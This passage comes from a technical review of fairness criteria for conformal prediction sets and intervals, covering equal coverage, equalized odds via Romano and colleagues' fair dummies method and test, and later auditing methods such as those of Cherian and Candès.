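Liu and colleagues then compared five calibration methods on all four datasets. In every dataset, methods with smaller coverage gaps tended to have higher maximum ratios, and methods with smaller gaps in set size tended to have lower maximum ratios. But each trend rests on only five methods, and those with small coverage gaps generally had large size gaps, so the trends cannot separate their effects. Liu and colleagues leave the causal question to future work and do not intend their simulation to replace studies with people. Their language models often confined their answers to the set, and a doctor or loan officer may rely on it much less. Such a simulation can help researchers choose what to test on people by showing that a pattern recurs across methods and datasets.

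As a compromise, they favour label-clustered calibration, which Tiffany Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023. It groups labels with similar conformity scores into clusters and calibrates each cluster separately, but applies the same thresholds to every protected group. This guarantees coverage within each cluster of labels, but not for women or men separately.

Liu and colleagues prove that the difference in average set size between two groups is at most the sum of three terms:

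- the largest spread in average set size among labels in the same cluster;
- the spread in average set size between clusters;
- the difference in average set size between the groups when people with the same true label are compared.

Using more clusters reduces the first term but tends to increase the second. Group-wise calibration can increase the third because it applies different thresholds to people with the same label. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it explains how clustering might help but doesn't prove that it does. In the biography and speech data, the size gap was smallest with two clusters.

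Backward conformal prediction, which limits the size of the sets and lets coverage vary, gave more equal results than label-clustered calibration for photographs and biographies, where it had the lowest maximum ratio. However, its sets were larger, and they improved accuracy less than label-clustered sets in every task. Its maximum ratios were also considerably higher for speech and income. Group-wise calibration and a related method improved accuracy the most in the biography task, though unequally. For income, group-wise sets averaged 7.16 of the ten brackets, compared with 5.35 for ordinary sets.

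### Equal coverage among people with the same outcome

Another objection is that equalized coverage averages over people with very different outcomes. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* points out that this also makes interval lengths hard to interpret. If a method covers low-income men more often than low-income women, longer intervals for the men may reflect the extra coverage, even if the model is no less certain about them. Equal opportunity of coverage requires

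P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a, Y = y) = P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | Y = y)

for every group a and outcome y, with marginal coverage of at least 90%. It differs from equalized coverage in the same way that equalized odds differs from demographic parity.

This criterion conflicts with equalized coverage when outcomes differ between groups and coverage varies with the outcome. An analyst could satisfy both by covering every outcome 90% of the time, but this requires very wide intervals because extreme outcomes are hard to predict. In a test on salary data, a method aiming for equal coverage across outcomes produced intervals about 160,000 wide on average, compared with 94,000 for equalized coverage.

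The paper's own method sorts the calibration cases into bins by their true outcome (20 bins in the main experiments) and calculates a separate correction for each group in each bin. Both groups have the same target coverage within a bin. The targets can vary between bins as long as they average 90%, and the method chooses them to keep the intervals short. Since a new person's outcome is unknown, the method works out which part of each bin belongs in the interval and combines the parts, so the result sometimes has gaps.

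| Data | Method | Average coverage gap within bins (points) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Equalized coverage | 5.0 | 93,994 |
| Salaries | Binned method | 3.1 | 91,970 |
| Medical expenditure | Equalized coverage | 6.5 | 32.1 |
| Medical expenditure | Binned method | 4.0 | 23.1 |

In the medical data, the binned method covered 92.7% of white people and 88.5% of non-white people, so overall coverage became less equal across the two groups. The method's intervals are narrower partly because they cover hard-to-predict outcomes less often. If those outcomes belong to the heaviest users of medical care, the method can serve these people poorly as long as it does so equally for each race. The analyst can prevent this by setting a higher coverage target for their bin.

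Cresswell and colleagues also classify this criterion as procedural, because it concerns coverage and not how people use the intervals. They did not include the criterion in their trials.

### What remains of the 2020 proposal

The trials are evidence that equal coverage is not enough for fairness. Romano and colleagues came close to saying it was enough in 2020, when they wrote that with equal coverage "each group enjoys identical treatment". The trials also weaken the line they drew between statistics and policy. If the size of a prediction set affects how accurately people decide, an analyst who chooses how to calibrate the sets is already influencing those decisions.

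The coverage guarantee still holds, and so does the case for stating uncertainty honestly. Cresswell and colleagues told participants what coverage to expect, but coverage differed by 11.4 points between age groups, so a single figure of 90% could not have been accurate for all of them. Participants could not collect more data or improve the model, so the study did not test the response that Romano and colleagues had hoped for. All the tasks involved choosing a label, and it is still unknown whether a wider range of predicted grades would impair an admissions officer's judgement in the same way.

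Later researchers have drawn different conclusions from the trials. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, cite them as a reason to look beyond group criteria. They construct sets that would stay the same if a person's sensitive attribute had been different, which requires a causal model of how the attribute affects the person's other features. Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues (2025), in *FedCF*, cite the same trials as evidence that ordinary conformal prediction is not calibrated for fairness. They still limit coverage gaps between groups, but across organisations that cannot pool their data, and they accept larger sets as a result.

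## Training and testing for equalized odds with resampled attributes

An analyst can add equalized coverage to a finished model, but equalized odds usually requires changing the predictions. Romano and colleagues do this by comparing people's real sensitive attributes with artificial ones, which they call fair dummies. They use the same comparison to test whether a model violates equalized odds.

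### Fair dummies

A fair dummy Ã is a random draw from P(A | Y), the distribution of the sensitive attribute among people with the same true outcome. For example, suppose 20% of a lender's borrowers belong to group 1 and the rest to group 0, and 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 repay. Out of 100 borrowers, 12 from group 1 and 24 from group 0 repay, while 8 from group 1 and 56 from group 0 default. Each repayer gets the dummy value 1 with probability 12/36, or 1/3, and each defaulter gets it with probability 8/64, or 1/8.

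The draw depends on whether the borrower repaid but not on what the model predicted. Ŷ and Ã are therefore independent given Y, so the dummies satisfy equalized odds however biased the model is. Romano and colleagues prove (as Proposition 1) that the real attributes satisfy it exactly when

(Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, Ã, Y) have the same distribution.

Outcomes relate to groups and to predictions in the same way in both triples, so the triples can differ only in how predictions relate to groups among people with the same outcome. The dummy attributes have no such relation to predictions, so the triples match only if the real attributes have none either. This replaces a question about conditional independence with a comparison of two samples, for which statisticians have many tools.

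### The training method

Romano and colleagues train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell real triples from dummy ones. If the two distributions match, it can do no better than guessing. The main model is trained against it, to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × (penalty for being caught + γ × covariance penalty).

The analyst chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to trade accuracy against equalized odds. Each round of training has three steps:

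1. Draw a fresh dummy for everyone in the training set.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates the triples better.
3. Adjust the model so that it predicts well and the discriminator does worse.

Training two networks against each other is often unstable, and the covariance penalty is meant to steady it. The penalty measures the difference between the predictions' covariance with the real attributes and their covariance with the dummies, which is zero under equalized odds. The analyst needs people's attributes during training but not necessarily afterwards, whereas equalized coverage also requires them at prediction time.

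### Two simulations

In the first simulation, the outcome is three times one feature plus noise. That feature differs between the majority (90% of people) and the minority, and group membership is not an input to the model. The second simulation, which Romano and colleagues describe in their supplement, compares models that do and do not use the sensitive attribute as a feature. The errors below are root mean squared errors, and a small p-value is evidence that the model violates equalized odds.

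| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation, ordinary | 1.79 | 5.48 | 2.40 | 0.001 |
| First simulation, with penalty | 3.41 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 0.476 |
| Second, without A, ordinary | 1.020 | 1.659 | 1.098 | 0.001 |
| Second, without A, with penalty | 1.303 | 1.240 | 1.297 | 0.629 |
| Second, with A, ordinary | 1.007 | 1.175 | 1.025 | 0.001 |
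| Second, with A, with penalty | 1.061 | 1.053 | 1.061 | 0.402 |

(The supplement's column headings swap the majority and the minority, but the overall errors only make sense in the order given here.)

In the first simulation, the penalty nearly doubled the majority's error and raised overall error by about 40%. Some of this increase was probably avoidable. A linear model satisfies equalized odds here only if it gives both features the same weight. The best common weight is 2.7, with an error of 3.02 in each group, so the trained model performed somewhat worse than the best fair one.

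Most of the remaining increase in error comes from withholding the attribute. A model given each person's group could use the right feature for everyone, which would satisfy equalized odds with an error of only 1. Using the attribute also helped in the second simulation, where the penalty raised overall error by 18% without the attribute but by less than 4% with it. Equalized odds can therefore raise error much more where the law forbids a lender to use the attribute.

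### Experiments on real data

Romano and colleagues also tried the method on three real data sets:

- the medical expenditure survey, with race as the sensitive attribute;
- violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, divided by whether more than 10% of residents were African American;
- 12,958 nursery school applications, ranked in four classes, with the family's financial standing as the sensitive attribute.

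They compared it with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network is trained to predict the attribute, and with a penalty based on HGR, a measure of correlation. Each comparison used 20 random splits of the data, and no model used the sensitive attribute as a feature.

On the medical and crime data, the ordinary models got small p-values, while those of all three fairness methods were spread between 0 and 1, as one would expect under equalized odds. The fairness methods had slightly larger errors than the ordinary models, and fair dummies did a little better than the other two. Raising λ on the medical data raised the p-values. (One sentence of the paper has the prediction error falling as λ rises, but the discussion cites the same graph as evidence that fairness costs accuracy.)

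Accuracy fell much more on the nursery data, where all the methods that seemed to achieve equalized odds made considerably more mistakes than the ordinary models. Romano and colleagues then used group-wise calibration to turn the nursery predictions into prediction sets. Every method reached 90% coverage in both groups. Among the models that roughly satisfied equalized odds, a neural network trained with fair dummies had the smallest sets.

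These comparisons make all the fairness methods look somewhat better than they are. Romano and colleagues tuned each method on the entire data set, looking for settings that gave accurate predictions and passed the fair dummies test, so the good p-values are partly a result of this search. They then used new random splits for the evaluation, but concede that "some optimism" remains.

### The test

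The fair dummies test works on any model, however the analyst trained it. If a model satisfies equalized odds, knowing a person's group should not help anyone guess its prediction once they know the true outcome. The test checks this as follows:

1. Split the test data in two. On the first half, fit a function r(A, Y) that guesses the model's prediction from the attribute and the outcome.
2. On the second half, compute the mean squared error of these guesses, t*.
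3. Replace the attributes in the second half with fresh dummies and compute the error again. Do this K times, to get t(1), …, t(K).
4. Report

p = (1 + number of dummy errors t(k) that are no larger than t*) / (K + 1).

If the real attributes carry extra information about the predictions, t* will be smaller than most of the dummy errors. With K = 999 and no dummy doing as well as the real attributes, p is 1/1000, or 0.001. If 49 do as well or better, p is 0.05. (In the June preprint, Romano and colleagues printed the inequality the wrong way round, which would give the worst violations p-values near 1.)

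The test is valid for much the same reason that the coverage guarantee holds. Under equalized odds, the real attributes are one more draw from P(A | Y), so t* is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 errors, and the p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. For this to hold, the data must be independent draws from one population, and the dummies must be drawn from the true P(A | Y).

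A large p-value does not prove that a model is fair, because the test may have too little data or r may give poor estimates. Since r is fitted to estimate the average prediction, the standard version is also unlikely to detect a model whose predictions are right on average in both groups but more scattered in one. Romano and colleagues warn that the test is not guaranteed to detect every violation. An analyst can use a different test statistic, and the test will still be valid.

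### Errors in estimating P(A | Y)

In practice nobody knows P(A | Y). For a yes-or-no attribute, Romano and colleagues estimate how outcomes are distributed in each group and apply Bayes' rule. For a continuous attribute, they suggest quantile regression.

If the estimated distribution of the attributes is wrong, the test's false alarm rate can exceed 5% by at most the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of all the attributes in the test data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. The bound holds because the test would be valid if the real attributes had come from the estimated distribution.

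This limit is often too loose to be reassuring. Suppose the test data contain 1,000 repayers, each with a 1/3 chance of belonging to group 1. If the analyst's estimate of that chance is off by 1.5 percentage points, a typical error when estimating from another 1,000 repayers, the distance is about 0.38 and the false alarm rate could reach 43%. Lowering that to 9% requires an estimate within 0.15 percentage points, which takes data on about 100,000 repayers. These rates are worst cases over all possible test statistics, and the actual rates may be far lower. Still, the p-values in the real-data experiments are approximate, even though the theorem is exact.

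### The reviewers' objections

Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Romano and colleagues asked why the paper relied on p-values instead of measuring the violation directly. For yes-or-no predictions, one can report the gap in error rates between groups. The authors answered that their test checks for equalized odds and does not introduce a new notion of fairness. One reviewer replied that this missed the question. The authors also added the graph of results for different values of λ, but they again measured fairness by p-values.

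In the second simulation, both ordinary models got a p-value of 0.001, but the gap in error between the groups was 0.64 for the model without the attribute and 0.17 for the one with it. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a violation, so with enough data even a trivial violation will produce a tiny p-value. In defence of the test, there is no obvious single gap to report when both the outcome and the prediction are continuous.

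Another complaint was that the training method is heuristic. The authors agreed that it has no guarantee, but knew of no method with one outside binary classification. A third reviewer wondered whether the method might discourage a perfect predictor. It does not, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so the discriminator cannot tell the real attributes from the resampled ones.

The same reviewer wanted a comparison with counterfactual fairness, the causal approach that Guldogan and colleagues later applied to prediction sets. The meta-review of the paper by Romano and colleagues called randomization tests for fairness "very useful" but suggested a small evaluation on data with a known causal graph. Romano and colleagues said an extension to counterfactual fairness was feasible but did not add the evaluation, so the paper does not show how well its models meet a causal standard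 of fairness.

### Several attributes at once

Drawing dummies becomes difficult when A combines several attributes, such as race, sex and age, because P(A | Y) then has many dimensions. In *FairICP*, Lai and Guan (2024) avoid estimating it by shuffling the real attributes among the people in the data, favouring shuffles that give people attributes consistent with their outcomes. This requires only P(Y | A), the distribution of a single outcome.

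For example, suppose the invented lender has one repayer and one defaulter, one from group 1 and the other from group 0. If the repayer is from group 1, the probability of these outcomes is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the repayer is from group 0, it is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The method therefore assigns group 1 to the repayer with probability 0.42/0.54 = 7/9. Working from P(A | Y) gives the same answer, because it differs from P(Y | A) only by factors that are the same for every shuffle.

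Lai and Guan prove that under equalized odds the shuffled data have the same distribution as the real data. The converse holds only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows. In simulations with 500 training cases, their method and fair dummies balanced accuracy and fairness about equally well with few attributes, but theirs did better as the number of attributes rose towards ten. It also did better on the crime data, especially when they protected the percentages of African American, Hispanic and Asian residents together. On COMPAS data with race and sex as attributes, it performed about as well as a method designed for that kind of problem. Lai and Guan presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

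Lai and Guan also measure violations directly, as the NeurIPS reviewers had wanted. Their main measure is the kernel partial correlation, which is 0 if the prediction is independent of the attributes given the outcome and 1 if the attributes and the outcome determine it completely. They prefer it on real data because it does not depend on an estimate of P(A | Y), whereas a resampling test is only as reliable as its samples. In simulations where they knew the true distribution, the kernel partial correlation and the resampling test generally agreed.

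In *Kernel-Based Equalized Odds*, Ni and Huo (2025) derived error bounds for another direct measure and called these bounds "practical certificates of fairness compliance". Romano and colleagues had no such bounds in 2020. Ni and Huo's work is mainly theoretical, and they leave empirical studies for later.

### Auditing many groups

A court or regulator also cannot learn from a single p-value which groups a model treats badly. But an auditor who tests 58 groups separately at the 5% level should expect about three false alarms even if the model is perfectly fair. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods that account for these false alarms. The methods require only the model's predictions on held-out data with known outcomes. For each group, they estimate a disparity, such as the group's false positive rate minus the overall rate.

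An auditor can use the methods to certify groups or to flag them. Certifying means giving bounds on the disparities that hold for all groups at once. Cherian and Candès resample the data with replacement several hundred times, and each time record the largest change in any group's estimated disparity, scaled for group size. These largest changes determine the margin of error, which is wider for smaller groups. The groups may overlap, and there may be infinitely many, such as all possible age ranges.

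To flag groups, they compute a p-value for each one and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the false discovery rate (the expected share of flags that are wrong). They accept a weaker guarantee for flagging because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly declaring the model fair to it.

They applied both methods to COMPAS scores for 6,781 people, grouped by race, sex and age. (The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) Holding the false discovery rate at 10%, they flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average. Among African American defendants, the flagged groups were the younger ones. But nearly every group under 25 was also flagged, so the disparity that ProPublica had reported by race was partly one of age.

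Cherian and Candès also checked the developers' defence that high-risk scores were equally trustworthy for both races. They certified, with 90% confidence, that among defendants with high-risk scores, black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. But on this measure they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, for whom a high-risk score was at least five percentage points less reliable than average.

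An auditor can check equalized odds by running the method twice, once on true positive rates and once on false positive rates. This shows how large any violation is and where it occurs, without requiring an estimate of P(A | Y). The method also works for coverage. Using 4,000 simulated cases, Cherian and Candès examined the coverage of prediction intervals over 1,275 ranges of a feature that runs from 0 to 5. They found with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1. An analyst could use this kind of audit to look for poorly covered groups that nobody had thought to calibrate on.

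All these guarantees hold only in large samples. In simulations with 100 or 200 cases, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time held only 81% to 87% of the time. Cherian and Candès published a revised version in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in May 2024.

Later work addresses practical obstacles to auditing. True outcomes can be expensive to collect, particularly in medicine, where someone may have to review each patient's records. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) combines a small set of cases with known outcomes and a large set without them, filling in the missing outcomes statistically. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) addresses privacy with a protocol that generates a proof for others to verify. For a model made of 100 small decision trees and a data set of 10,000 cases, generating the proof took 42 seconds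 and verifying it took two.
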